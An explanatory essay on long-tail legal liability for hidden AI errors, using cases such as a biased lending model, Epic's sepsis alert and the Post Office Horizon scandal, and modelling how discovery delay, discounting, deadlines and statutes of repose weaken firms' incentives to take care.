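# Long-tail liability and incentives for safer AI deployment

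## What long-tail liability is and how AI errors stay hidden

Long-tail liability is liability for harm that is discovered or claimed many years after the conduct that caused it. The "tail" is the period in which claims can still come in. A car crash has a short tail because the injured driver knows when and where it happened and which other car was involved, and can claim soon afterward. Asbestos, a mineral once common in insulation, has a very long tail because people are usually diagnosed 20 to 40 years after breathing in the fibers.

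The legal scholar Kenneth Abraham gives the standard account in *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution*. In a long-tail claim, wrongful conduct causes latent bodily injury or property damage that becomes apparent only many years later. Abraham's two model cases are asbestos, which people breathed in at work, and hazardous waste that seeps gradually from a storage site into the groundwater. In both, the damage continues unnoticed. The latency period is the time between the harmful conduct and the discovery of the harm.

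By 2018, according to *Courts as Policymakers*, asbestos claims had involved more than 850,000 plaintiffs and 8,300 defendants and had cost $70 billion. Abraham argues in a newer article that hardly anyone in law or insurance saw this kind of litigation coming. John Goldberg, who reviewed that article for Jotwell in March 2026, is not fully persuaded, and points out that scholars were already discussing class actions for "mass torts" before 1966. The disagreement matters because a future claim can lead a firm to take extra care only if the firm expects it.

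Abraham suggested that new technologies might one day put courts through something similar. AI is an obvious candidate because some of its mistakes are hard to see. A latent error is a flaw in an AI system, or in something made with it, that can do harm before anyone notices it. Two kinds of firm may be liable for such an error: the developer, which builds the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it on its own customers, patients, staff or applicants.

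### Fault, damages and insurance

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person make the wrongdoer pay. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) defines two of its rules that often come up in discussions of AI. Negligence law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries, so the claimant must show that the defendant was careless. Under strict products liability, a commercial seller pays for injuries from the foreseeable use of a defective product, even if the seller was careful. The defect can be in the design, the manufacturing or the information that came with the product.

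How liability law applies to AI is unsettled. A developer's exposure may depend on whether a court treats an algorithm as a product or a service, as Weil and colleagues note for self-driving software. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, propose different legal approaches for different AI harms but leave open whether tort law can manage that. Much hidden AI harm is also not physical. Someone who never got a job interview has not suffered the kind of injury negligence law mainly protects against, which is why the hiring and credit cases below rest on statutes.

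A claimant who wins normally gets compensatory damages, which is money to make up for the loss. *Regulation* (1982) explained that in a suit against the asbestos maker Manville, these damages covered pain and suffering, medical expenses and lost earnings. But the claimant first had to show that Manville had supplied the asbestos that caused the harm, which was hard because the market had many suppliers.

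Defendants often do not pay damages alone. Under a liability insurance policy, the insurer, in exchange for a premium, pays damages the policyholder owes to others, up to a limit. *What is Insurance for Tort Law?* explains that insurance also affects which cases people bring and who defends them. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that existing "silent" policies, which do not expressly address AI, already cover AI liability.

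Liability is meant to deter harm as well as compensate for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls conventional liability a "stick" because a firm that expects to be held liable later behaves differently now. Older work on pollution, such as *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, uses the same reasoning. Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $50 million of harm, so the expected damages are $500,000. The firm should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the flaw, but only if it expects to have to pay for the harm.

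### Four ways an AI error stays hidden

Sometimes the person affected never sees the decision being made. Earnest Operations, a student loan company, launched a refinancing product in 2015 and used a model to score applicants. One input was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. Earnest used this input until September 13, 2017. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that it penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. The public learned of this on July 10, 2025, when the Attorney General published *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, almost ten years after the launch and almost eight after Earnest stopped using the input, though the investigators must have known somewhat earlier.

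Earnest denies the allegations. The original model was also a simple scorecard whose variables and weights people had picked by hand, and it counts as AI only under the settlement's broad definition. The case still shows how a bad decision can stay hidden. US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons. According to the state, Earnest's employees chose those reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions left out educational variables such as the default rate. When the true reason was missing, the employee picked another. An applicant whose college had lowered the score could therefore receive a letter giving a different reason, and would have had no cause to suspect the model.

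Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI decision-making in hiring still happens mostly without job seekers' knowledge. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed that month against Eightfold AI, which sells candidate rankings to large employers. Applicants sued over what they called "hidden" reports that they had no chance to correct. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023, argues that rejections within hours or minutes of applying point to an automated screen, according to Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates*. Workday replies that employers make the final decision. People who keep challenging a decision can learn of the AI's involvement much sooner. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old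 Medicare patient who found out about the AI on the third denial of the same injection.

Other errors show only in statistics across many cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had evaluated it. An independent study of 38,455 hospital stays, reported in June 2021, found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were right. It scored 0.63 for telling patients with sepsis from those without, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports these figures and explains that nobody on the wards had noticed the problem because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge accuracy across a population.

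Those figures work out to about 66 sepsis cases per 1,000 stays. The model flagged 22 of them, missed 44, and raised some 160 false alarms. A nurse would see one real case in roughly every eight alerts, which is annoying but not obviously a malfunction. The 44 missed patients produced no alert, so nothing drew attention to the error. When one of them got worse, the decline looked like the result of sepsis itself, which is dangerous anyway.

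Epic disputed the study. It told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before deployment. It has since said, in a report collected by the AI Incident Database, that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with its model. The first reply bears on liability because it shifts the checking from the developer to the deployer. In 2023, 65% of nonfederal US hospitals used predictive models built into their health records, but hospitals often skip testing them on their own patients first, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

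A tool can also work well when it is sold and fail later. A risk algorithm at the Veterans Affairs health system performed worse as the pandemic led to fewer in-person visits, admissions and lab tests, one of the researchers told HMP Global Learning Network.

An AI error can also stay hidden in a product long after the AI's work on it is done. An AI system might write software that passes every test but mishandles a rare date, or help with a structural drawing that understates the load from wet snow. Nobody may notice the mistake until that date arrives or the snow falls, when the software is already in use and the building is already up. Well-dated AI cases of this sort are scarce, partly because AI-written code and AI-assisted designs have not been in wide use for long. The closest recent evidence concerns documents. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026)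 reported in October that doctors' review had failed to catch certain AI errors before the papers reached patients. A wrong line that passes review becomes part of the record, and the next doctor may treat it as fact. Omissions are even harder to catch because they leave nothing on the page to notice. Stanford's Shah gave Scientific American the example of a summary that leaves out the word "fever."

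A medical case that involved no AI shows how long a stored error can last. The formula that laboratories used to estimate kidney function included a correction for race from a 1999 study. A task force of US kidney specialists did not recommend dropping it until 2021. KevinMD's *What the eGFR race correction teaches us about AI* (2026) notes that no one had concealed the assumption. Clinicians saw a number on a screen, with no sign of what had gone into it.

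The remaining kind of harm is injury that builds up slowly, which most resembles asbestos and is the least documented so far. The best legal lead comes from social media, where juries in two US trials returned verdicts in 2026. Stegmaier and Alexander (2026), in *Changes Are Coming*, take the verdicts as a sign that American tort law is expanding. Such claims concern damage from repeated use rather than from an event on a single day. For AI itself there are mostly warnings. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reported in September that a senior executive at the hospital system Banner Health fears AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. If so, the eventual victim is a patient whose doctor has relied on a tool for years and no longer spots its mistakes. Nobody has yet established when an injury of this kind occurred or how long it took to appear, and such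 an injury would be hard to prove.

### The Post Office Horizon case

The fullest record of a hidden software error concerns Horizon, the accounting system used by Britain's Post Office. Horizon was conventional software, not AI, but it had both a developer, Fujitsu, and a deployer, the Post Office. The official inquiry has set out who knew what and when.

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in about September 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees already knew the system could show false losses in a branch's accounts. Postmasters, who ran the branches and had to cover any shortfall, began complaining almost at once. Alan Bates reported problems in 2000, according to The Independent's *The key events leading up to Post Office inquiry report publication*. The Post Office maintained that the data was reliable, and between 2000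 and 2013 used it to prosecute postmasters in England and Wales for theft, false accounting and fraud. Courts across the United Kingdom wrongly convicted many hundreds of people.

About 555 claimants sued together, and in 2019, some twenty years after the rollout began, a judge accepted their main contentions in two judgments. By July 2025 the redress schemes had about 10,000 eligible claimants. Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its response to the inquiry's report, put the payments so far at over £1.2 billion, to 9,100 people. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported that in June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still pressing ministers to clear the remaining claims by the end of the year and Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately.

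An error can be latent for legal purposes even when quite a few people know about it. People at Fujitsu knew of the flaw before the first branch went live, and the victims suspected it within months. It still took two decades to get a court to accept it, against an organization that held the technical evidence and insisted the system was sound.

### Where AI differs from asbestos

Many AI failures create little or no long-tail liability because people notice them quickly. When a self-driving car hits someone, the time and the injured person are known, and the manufacturer hears about it the same day. When an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, books the wrong flight, the traveler finds out from the confirmation. Firms have commercial reasons to fix mistakes like these even without the threat of lawsuits. Latent errors don't produce this early feedback, so the incentive to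 prevent them has to come more from the prospect of late claims.

Asbestos is a useful but limited comparison for AI errors, and the biggest difference is probably the cause of the latency. Asbestos disease takes decades to develop, whereas an applicant turned down by a biased model loses the loan that same day, but discovering the bias takes years. AI firms can often shorten this delay by checking for errors, while asbestos makers could not have shortened the latency of mesothelioma. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used algorithm for selecting patients for extra care had used past spending as a stand-in for illness, and so understated the needs of Black patients, on whom hospitals spent less. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* points out that checking the algorithm's predictions by racial group would have exposed the problem. The developer and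 the health system could have done this before deployment.

Developers may also update an AI model many times a year, whereas asbestos insulation stays in a wall for decades. An update can fix a flaw for every user overnight, but it can also remove the version that did the harm before anyone has examined it. A new version may not fix the problem, either. Fujitsu released a new version of Horizon in 2010, but it also showed illusory losses. The state alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly or wholly to replicate decisions made under the earlier one.

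No one logged which fibers a shipyard worker breathed in 1955, but a lender can log every input, score and decision, and the settlement requires Earnest to do so. Earnest must keep an inventory of its models, with their training data and dates of use, and retain the documents behind each decision for four years. This is better than the records of asbestos exposure, but four years would not have been enough in Earnest's own case, because it had stopped using the disputed input almost eight years before the settlement. Other firms may keep fewer records, or none.

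Finally, one error reaches many people in identical form. By industry estimates, tools of the kind Obermeyer and colleagues audited are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Weil and colleagues warn that if only a few developers supply the leading models, the failure of one model may affect many applications. A single audit could expose the same flaw for everyone at once, and a developer with no claims might face thousands within days. Each claimant would still have to show personal harm, for example that a patient whose sepsis was missed would have done better with a timely alert.

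### From error to payment

Before the responsible firm or its insurer pays for a latent error, someone must discover the harm and trace it to the AI system. The claimant must then sue before the legal deadline, which may run from the discovery or from a much earlier date, such as the sale. Either an insurance policy must cover the claim, which can depend on the year of the harm or the year of the lawsuit, or the firm must still exist and have the money to pay. If a claimant has a 70% chance of getting past each of four such obstacles, only about one claim in four ends in payment. Even a paid claim makes the AI system safer only if the people who built or deployed it anticipated the claim years earlier and took more care because of it.

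## How delay weakens the incentive to take care

A firm that pays for all the harm it causes has a financial reason to take the right amount of care. In the standard model, set out in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), the firm spends an amount x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm H. Each extra dollar spent on care lowers the probability, but by less than the one before. The total cost to society is x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm, and economists call the level of care that minimizes it efficient. If the firm must pay H whenever the accident happens, its own expected cost is also x + p(x)H, so the efficient level of care minimizes the firm's cost too.

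*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) reaches this result by assuming that all parties are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average gains and losses, and that the legal system costs nothing to run. The basic model also leaves out time, so the accident, the claim and the payment all happen at once.

Suppose instead that the firm expects to pay only a share S of the harm. Its expected cost is now x + S × p(x)H, and it spends too little on care. A firm that pays for all the harm spends on care until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected harm. At S = 0.45, the firm stops while another dollar would still prevent about $2.20 of expected harm. It would spend no more than $225,000 to remove the flaw in the earlier example, where expected damages were $500,000.

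In Shavell's model, customers supply the missing incentive if they can see how risky each firm's product is. They pay less for riskier products, so firms take efficient care even without liability. If buyers know only the average risk, a careful firm cannot charge more than a careless one, and without liability no firm takes care. Buyers of a system with a latent error know only the average risk at best, and the people a lender turns down are not its customers at all. Reputation does not help much either. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, a study of the chemical company DuPont, Shapira and Zingales (2026) conclude that reputation deters firms when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails when harm is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. Much of the incentive to prevent latent errors therefore depends on S.

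### The expected liability share

In a simple model, five numbers determine S:

- q is the chance that a claimant who has discovered the harm can trace it to the firm and prove the case.
- λ (lambda) is the yearly rate of discovery, so the mean latency is 1/λ years.
- r is the firm's discount rate, less any interest or growth in the award.
- h is the yearly chance that the firm disappears and leaves nobody to pay.
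- R is the number of years until repose, the final legal deadline.

Take $1 of harm that occurs today. The chance that it is still hidden after t years is e^(−λt), and the chance that someone then discovers it in the next short interval dt is λ dt. The chance that the firm still exists is e^(−ht). A dollar that the firm pays t years from now costs it only e^(−rt) in today's money. Multiplying all of these by q gives the expected cost of a claim that arises at that moment. Adding up every moment before the deadline gives the share:

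S = q × ∫₀ᴿ λe^(−(λ+r+h)t) dt = q × λ/(λ+r+h) × (1 − e^(−(λ+r+h)R))

Suppose every discovered harm leads to a successful claim (q = 1), r is 0.08, h is 0.05 and R is 10 years. With a mean latency of 8 years, λ is 0.125. In the firm's calculations, the hidden claim then shrinks at a rate of 25.5% a year, with 12.5 points from possible discovery, 8 from discounting and 5 from the chance that the firm disappears. Only discovery leads to payment, and it accounts for 12.5 of the 25.5 points, or 49%. The last factor in the formula removes claims that would arrive after year ten, which leaves 92% of that value. S is therefore 0.49 × 0.92, or about 0.45. With a mean latency of 25 years, the same steps give 0.24 × 0.82, or about 0.19.

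| What reduces the firm's expected payment | S at a mean latency of 8 years | S at a mean latency of 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year deadline only | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Discounting at 8% only | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 5% yearly chance of disappearing only | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Discounting and disappearance, no deadline | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| All three, and half of claims fail for lack of proof | 0.23 | 0.10 |

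At the shorter latency, discounting weakens the incentive most. At 25 years, the deadline weakens it about as much, since on its own it cuts off two-thirds of the harm. But these effects overlap. Abolishing the deadline at 25 years would raise S only from 0.19 to 0.24, because the deadline cuts off the latest claims, which already carry almost no weight in the firm's decisions because of discounting and the chance that the firm will no longer exist. Removing only the discounting would raise S to 0.26, and removing only the risk that the firm disappears would raise it to 0.23. A reform that fixes only one of these problems would therefore restore little of the incentive.

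The model assumes that discovery is equally likely in every year, which can overstate the incentive liability creates. Even with a mean latency of 25 years, a third of the harm comes to light in the first ten. Asbestos disease doesn't follow this pattern. If no harm appears for 20 years and the deadline falls at ten, S is zero. An AI error that surfaces only when somebody runs an audit, or when a rare date arrives, might follow either pattern.

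Setting q at 1 is also generous, because courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the chance that it caused the loss is above 50%, as Shavell explains. Suppose a faulty hiring model raises the number of qualified applicants turned away from 70 to 100. Each of the 100 has a 30% chance of being someone the fault affected, so each would lose in court, and the firm would pay nothing for the 30 rejections it caused. Some courts have instead used proportional liability, under which all 100 applicants would collect 30% of their loss and the firm's total payment would match the harm it caused.

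Legal costs can weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to take care. A victim sues only if the case is worth more than it costs to bring, so an error that costs each of a million people $50 may lead to no individual claims. But a firm that is sued also pays its own lawyers. If the defense adds 25 cents to every dollar of damages, a share of 0.45 becomes an effective 0.56.

### When delay leaves the incentive intact

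A firm that pays for harm late may still take enough care. Two errors can illustrate this, each leading to a payment ten years from now by a firm that discounts at 8% and is certain to survive and to lose in court.

In one case, a lender's model wrongly rejects an applicant today, costing the applicant $10,000. The lender pays $10,000 ten years later, without interest. That payment is worth about $4,500 today, so the lender has less than half the incentive to take care that it should have.

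In the other case, an AI-assisted drawing understates the weight of snow on a roof. The roof falls in ten years later and does $10 million of damage, which the design firm pays for in full that year. At a discount rate of 8%, that payment is worth about $4.5 million today. The damage is also ten years off, so if society discounts future losses at 8% too, the harm is equivalent to a $4.5 million loss today. The firm therefore has the right incentive to take care, even though it waits as long to pay as the lender does.

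In the roof case, the firm has too little incentive to take care if it discounts future losses more heavily than society does. If society discounts at 3%, the collapse counts as a loss of $7.4 million today, but the firm still values it at $4.5 million, or 61% of that. The incentive is also too weak if the claim fails because the firm has closed, the evidence is lost or the deadline for suing has passed. A deadline that runs from the date of the drawing could expire before the roof falls.

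Most documented AI errors, such as biased scores and missed cases of sepsis, look more like the loan. The formula for S describes these errors because it puts the harm at the start. For errors stored in software or buildings, ordinary discounting matters much less, and the main dangers are an impatient firm and claims that drop out before they are paid.

There is good evidence that firms are impatient. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, collected the rates that about 3,000 firms mentioned in calls with financial analysts. On average, firms required new projects to return 3 percentage points more than their cost of capital, which is the return their lenders and shareholders expect. Among US firms, the gap between required returns and the firms' own estimates of their cost of capital grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. *Sticky Discount Rates*, a related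 presentation, gives the example of the software company Intuit, which required 15% when it estimated its cost of capital at 9 or 9.5%. Firms that raised their required return also invested less the following year, so they seem to use these rates in real decisions.

It is less clear whether firms apply the same rates to future lawsuits. Standard finance theory would discount a liability that doesn't rise and fall with the economy at a lower, risk-free rate. Shapira and Zingales did this for DuPont, and even at that rate, sanctions of more than $1 billion, paid mostly in 2005 and 2017, came to only about $100 million when discounted to 1984. In the example with a mean latency of 8 years, a net rate of 3% gives an S of 0.53 and a net rate of 15% gives 0.37. Safety spending competes with other projects for money, and a manager who requires a 15% return on every project will probably require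 the same of safety spending.

### Strict liability and negligence

The analysis so far has assumed strict liability, under which the firm pays whether or not it was careless. Shavell shows that negligence also leads to efficient care when courts set the standard correctly and the firm expects to pay in full. When S falls below 1, the two rules give the firm different incentives to take care.

Suppose a year of testing an AI triage tool on a hospital's own patients costs $3 million and cuts expected harm from $12 million to $7 million. This precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm, more than it costs, so it is worth taking.

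With S at 0.45, under strict liability, the firm expects to pay 45% of $12 million without the precaution and 45% of $7 million with it. The precaution saves the firm about $2.3 million, which is less than it costs, so the firm skips it. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing, and a firm that skips it expects to pay 45% of $12 million. The precaution saves about $5.4 million, so the firm takes it.

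| Rule | Saving at S = 1 | Saving at S = 0.45 | Saving at S = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5.0m | $2.3m | $1.0m |
| Negligence, careless firm pays for all harm | $12.0m | $5.4m | $2.3m |
| Negligence, careless firm pays only for preventable harm | $5.0m | $2.3m | $1.0m |

Negligence does better because a firm that falls even one step below the standard becomes liable for all the harm, including harm that would have happened anyway. S can therefore fall a long way before the firm stops taking the precaution. Under strict liability, this precaution pays only if S is at least 0.60, while under negligence S can be as low as 0.25. With the other numbers unchanged, strict liability makes the precaution pay up to a mean latency of just under 5 years and negligence up to about 18, so neither rule works at 25 years.

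The cliff edge may not exist, though. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000) points out that most economic models make a careless firm pay for any accident that follows, including accidents that more care would not have prevented. The law is usually narrower. Shavell notes, for example, that a surgeon who operates carelessly is not liable for the death of a patient who would have died anyway. *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (Kahan, 1989) examines how this narrower rule affects care. If the careless firm pays only for the harm that proper care would have prevented, it expects to pay 45% of $5 million, or about $2.3 million. This is the same as under strict liability, so the firm again skips the precaution.

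Shavell kept the broader measure in the basic model mainly because courts often can't tell which accidents proper care would have prevented. They can tell for some AI errors. For example, a lender that has stored every application can rerun them without the disputed input and list the people whose result changes. Such records raise q by helping victims prove their claims, but they also let the firm show that the other rejections would have happened anyway. This is harder for a hospital, because rerunning a sepsis model shows which alerts were missing but not which patients an alert would have saved. So negligence probably keeps more of its advantage in medicine than in lending.

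A court also needs more information under negligence than under strict liability, where it needs to observe only the harm. It must work out how much care was efficient and how much the firm took, and with a latent error it must do so years later, perhaps for a model that no longer runs. Shavell adds that a court can't include in its standard any part of care that it can't observe. Strict liability still gives firms an incentive to take such care, though only in proportion to S. For AI, this care could include how thoroughly engineers looked into odd results that they never wrote down.

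Suppose the court in the example is equally likely to mistake a careful firm for a careless one as the reverse. The precaution is then worth its cost to the firm only if the court is right at least 72% of the time. At 70%, the expected saving falls to $2.8 million, less than the precaution costs. But Shavell shows that if the court's mistakes are usually small, a firm unsure how it will be judged may take more care than is efficient, to leave a margin for error. Large mistakes seem more likely when the court is judging a release from twenty years earlier.

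Strict liability normally discourages activities that do more harm than good, which is the main reason to prefer it to negligence here. A careful firm under negligence pays nothing for the $7 million of harm that remains, so it may deploy a system that it should not. Suppose deployment is worth $8 million to the firm. Even with the precaution, deployment costs society $10 million ($3 million in care and $7 million in harm), so the firm should not go ahead. Strict liability with full payment would stop it. At S = 0.45, however, delay removes this advantage. The firm skips the precaution, expects to pay $5.4 million and deploys anyway, leaving society $4 million worse off. Under negligence with the cliff edge, the firm also deploys but takes the precaution, and society loses $2 million.

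### Managers who leave before the claims arrive

So far "the firm" has meant its owners, but managers decide how much testing to do, and many will have moved on before a late claim arrives. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, quotes the scholar John Downer, who says that managers keep their positions for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter, so it is hard to make them answer for very rare accidents. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, also argues that frequent accidents leave less room for discounting the future. A manager whose product injures someone every month will still be in the job to deal with the injuries.

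For example, Shapira and Zingales reviewed the press coverage of DuPont's pollution and found that by the time the news came out, the decision-makers of the 1980s had died or retired, or the coverage did not mention them.

The formula can account for this by including the rate at which managers leave. If they stay for five years on average and ignore everything that happens afterward, this adds 20% a year to the discount rate and the rate at which firms disappear. S falls from 0.45 to 0.27 at a mean latency of 8 years, and from 0.19 to 0.11 at 25 years. In the triage example, under negligence with the cliff edge, taking the precaution would then save managers about $3.3 million at the shorter latency, barely more than the precaution costs.

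Paying managers in shares or stock options should give them a reason to avoid distant losses if investors anticipate those losses, because the share price then reflects them. DuPont's executives held options in 1984, which Shapira and Zingales take as one reason to think they wanted to maximize shareholder value. But investors may not suspect a latent error until long after the manager has sold, while a precaution shows up in this year's accounts as a cost or a delayed launch. Trout sees fierce competition for market share among the leading AI developers, which makes a delayed launch especially expensive. A founder who expects to own and run the company for decades has a longer horizon, but may not see the risk more realistically.

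### Multiplying damages by 1/S

If a firm expects to pay for only a fraction of the harm it causes, a court could in theory raise the damages to compensate. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. On this view, a firm that pays in one case out of four should pay four times the harm in that case.

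For late claims, the rule multiplies damages by 1/S, which is about 2.2 when mean latency is 8 years and 5.2 when it is 25. With this multiplier, the precaution in the triage example would again save the firm the full $5 million under strict liability, so the firm would take it.

A single multiplier, however, mixes two problems, the chance that a firm escapes liability and the discounting of later payments. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is about the first, which here comes from failed proof, vanished firms and expired deadlines. Without discounting, the firm in the 8-year example pays for 59% of the harm, which calls for a multiplier of 1.7. At 25 years the multiplier is 3.8. Interest from the date of the harm would correct for discounting more precisely than a multiplier, since it adds little to a claim that arrives in year one and a lot to a claim that arrives in year nine.

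The court would also have to know S. A case reaches trial only if someone has discovered the error and the firm still exists, so the judge can learn little from it about similar errors that never came to light. Too high a multiplier makes firms overcautious, especially under negligence, where a careful firm might pay several times the harm if a court wrongly finds it negligent. And a multiplier meant for latent errors makes no sense for a crash noticed the same day.

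A larger award can also change the figures used to calculate it. A firm that could have paid $10 million may be unable to pay $22 million, so some of the increase may go uncollected. Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier sanctions may give companies more reason to suppress information. Suppose multiplying damages by 2.2 leads a firm to run fewer checks and say less about odd results, so that the mean latency rises from 8 years to 12.5 and S drops from 0.45 to 0.33. The firm now expects to pay for about 74% of the harm, up from 45%, but victims wait years longer to learn what happened.

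## Time limits on claims: discovery rules and statutes of repose

In the formula for S, the legal deadline was a single number, R, counted from the day of the harm. Many legal systems instead set two deadlines, and a claimant has to meet both. The first is a limitation period, which starts when the claim comes into being. The second is a final cut-off, which starts with an act by the defendant, such as selling the product.

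### From injury to deadline

A claim accrues when the claimant could first go to court and get a remedy. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961* (1961), that is when the wrong is done, "regardless of the time when damage results." Michigan's courts read this as the moment the defendant's mistake harms the claimant, which can be later than the mistake. If a hospital installs a faulty triage tool in March, and in June the tool's advice leads a doctor to send a sick patient home, the claim accrues in June. If the limitation period is three years, the patient must sue by June three years later.

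A discovery rule postpones the start of the limitation period, but what the claimant must discover varies. In North Carolina, the period starts once the bodily harm is apparent, even if the patient doesn't know its cause. Under the new EU rules, it starts only when the claimant knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. The difference matters a great deal for AI errors, because the victim often sees the loss at once without knowing that software played a part.

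Lawyers refer to "should know" as notice. A claimant is on notice once a reasonable person in the same position would have asked questions and found the answer. A patient who gets worse after a sepsis diagnosis probably has no reason to ask about software, but a letter from the hospital saying it has withdrawn the software probably gives them one. A patient who throws that letter away may lose the claim three years later.

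If the defendant hides the facts, many courts suspend the limitation period until the claimant discovers them or should have. In Michigan, the claimant then has two years to sue. The claimant normally has to show that the defendant did something to mislead, because silence alone is usually not enough. According to the state in the Earnest case, the lender's rejection letters sometimes gave a substitute reason. Those letters might count as concealment if the lender meant to mislead, but the argument is weaker if an employee simply picked the nearest option from a drop-down menu.

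A statute of repose bars a claim after a set period, regardless of what the claimant knew. The period runs from the defendant's act, and in many jurisdictions even concealment does not extend it.

### CTS v. Waldburger

In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*, a claim over pollution expired 12 years before the claimants discovered the pollution. CTS made electronics at a plant in North Carolina from 1959 to 1985 and sold the land in 1987, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Decides CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*. In 2009 the owners of the site and of neighboring land learned from the Environmental Protection Agency that their groundwater was contaminated, and they sued in 2011. North Carolina barred injury and property suits filed more than ten years after the defendant's last culpable act, according to Taft's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of CERCLA Pre-Emption*. CTS's last such act was the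 1987 sale, so the deadline had passed in 1997.

The owners relied on the Superfund law, the federal statute on hazardous waste. As Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds that CERCLA Does Not Preempt State Statutes* (2014) describes, one section imposes a discovery rule on stricter state limitation periods, so they cannot start until the claimant knew, or should have known, that the release of a hazardous substance caused the damage. The owners argued that this section also displaced the state's ten-year cut-off.

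The US Supreme Court disagreed 7–2 in June 2014. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion, as the ABA Journal's *Superfund law doesn't pre-empt state outer limit for filing tort suit* summarizes it, relied on when each type of time limit starts. A limitation period runs from accrual, and a discovery rule moves the accrual date. Repose runs from the defendant's last act, so moving the accrual date does not affect it. The Court added that statutes of repose would no longer serve any real function under the owners' reading, the National Law Review reports.

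A study group's report to Congress had mentioned repealing statutes of repose, which the Court took as evidence that Congress knew they differed from statutes of limitations. The environmental lawyers' association ACOEL (2014) answered that a member of Congress who read the report could just as easily have thought a discovery rule would also deal with statutes of repose.

North Carolina's legislature exempted groundwater contamination from the cut-off later that month. In 2016 a federal appeals court held, in a leukemia case against CTS, that the cut-off does not apply to diseases. Only a handful of states had a relevant statute of repose. Still, the Supreme Court's ruling matters to anyone drafting a federal discovery rule for AI harms, because state cut-offs may survive such a rule unless its text also overrides statutes of repose.

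### Michigan's automated fraud system

A short deadline can harm claims as much as a final cut-off. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* arose from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money after the 2008 crisis, and in 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion. State auditors found that it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency responded by introducing MiDAS, at a cost of $52 million. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later admitted no human had double-checked the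 system's conclusions.

Some errors arose because employers report wages by the quarter and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency averaged them. Someone who earned a salary in January and drew benefits in March could therefore appear to have done both at once. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases to quarterly wage data.

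People often quote an error rate of 93% for MiDAS. It comes from a partial review of 22,427 cases, of which 20,965 turned out not to be fraud, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported. The full review gave lower figures. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covered 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed:

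| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Roughly 44,000 fraud findings, or 70% of the total, were wrong. The agency said that in most of these cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The fraud findings cost them heavy penalties on top of repayment. Carr describes garnished wages, foreclosures and bankruptcies.

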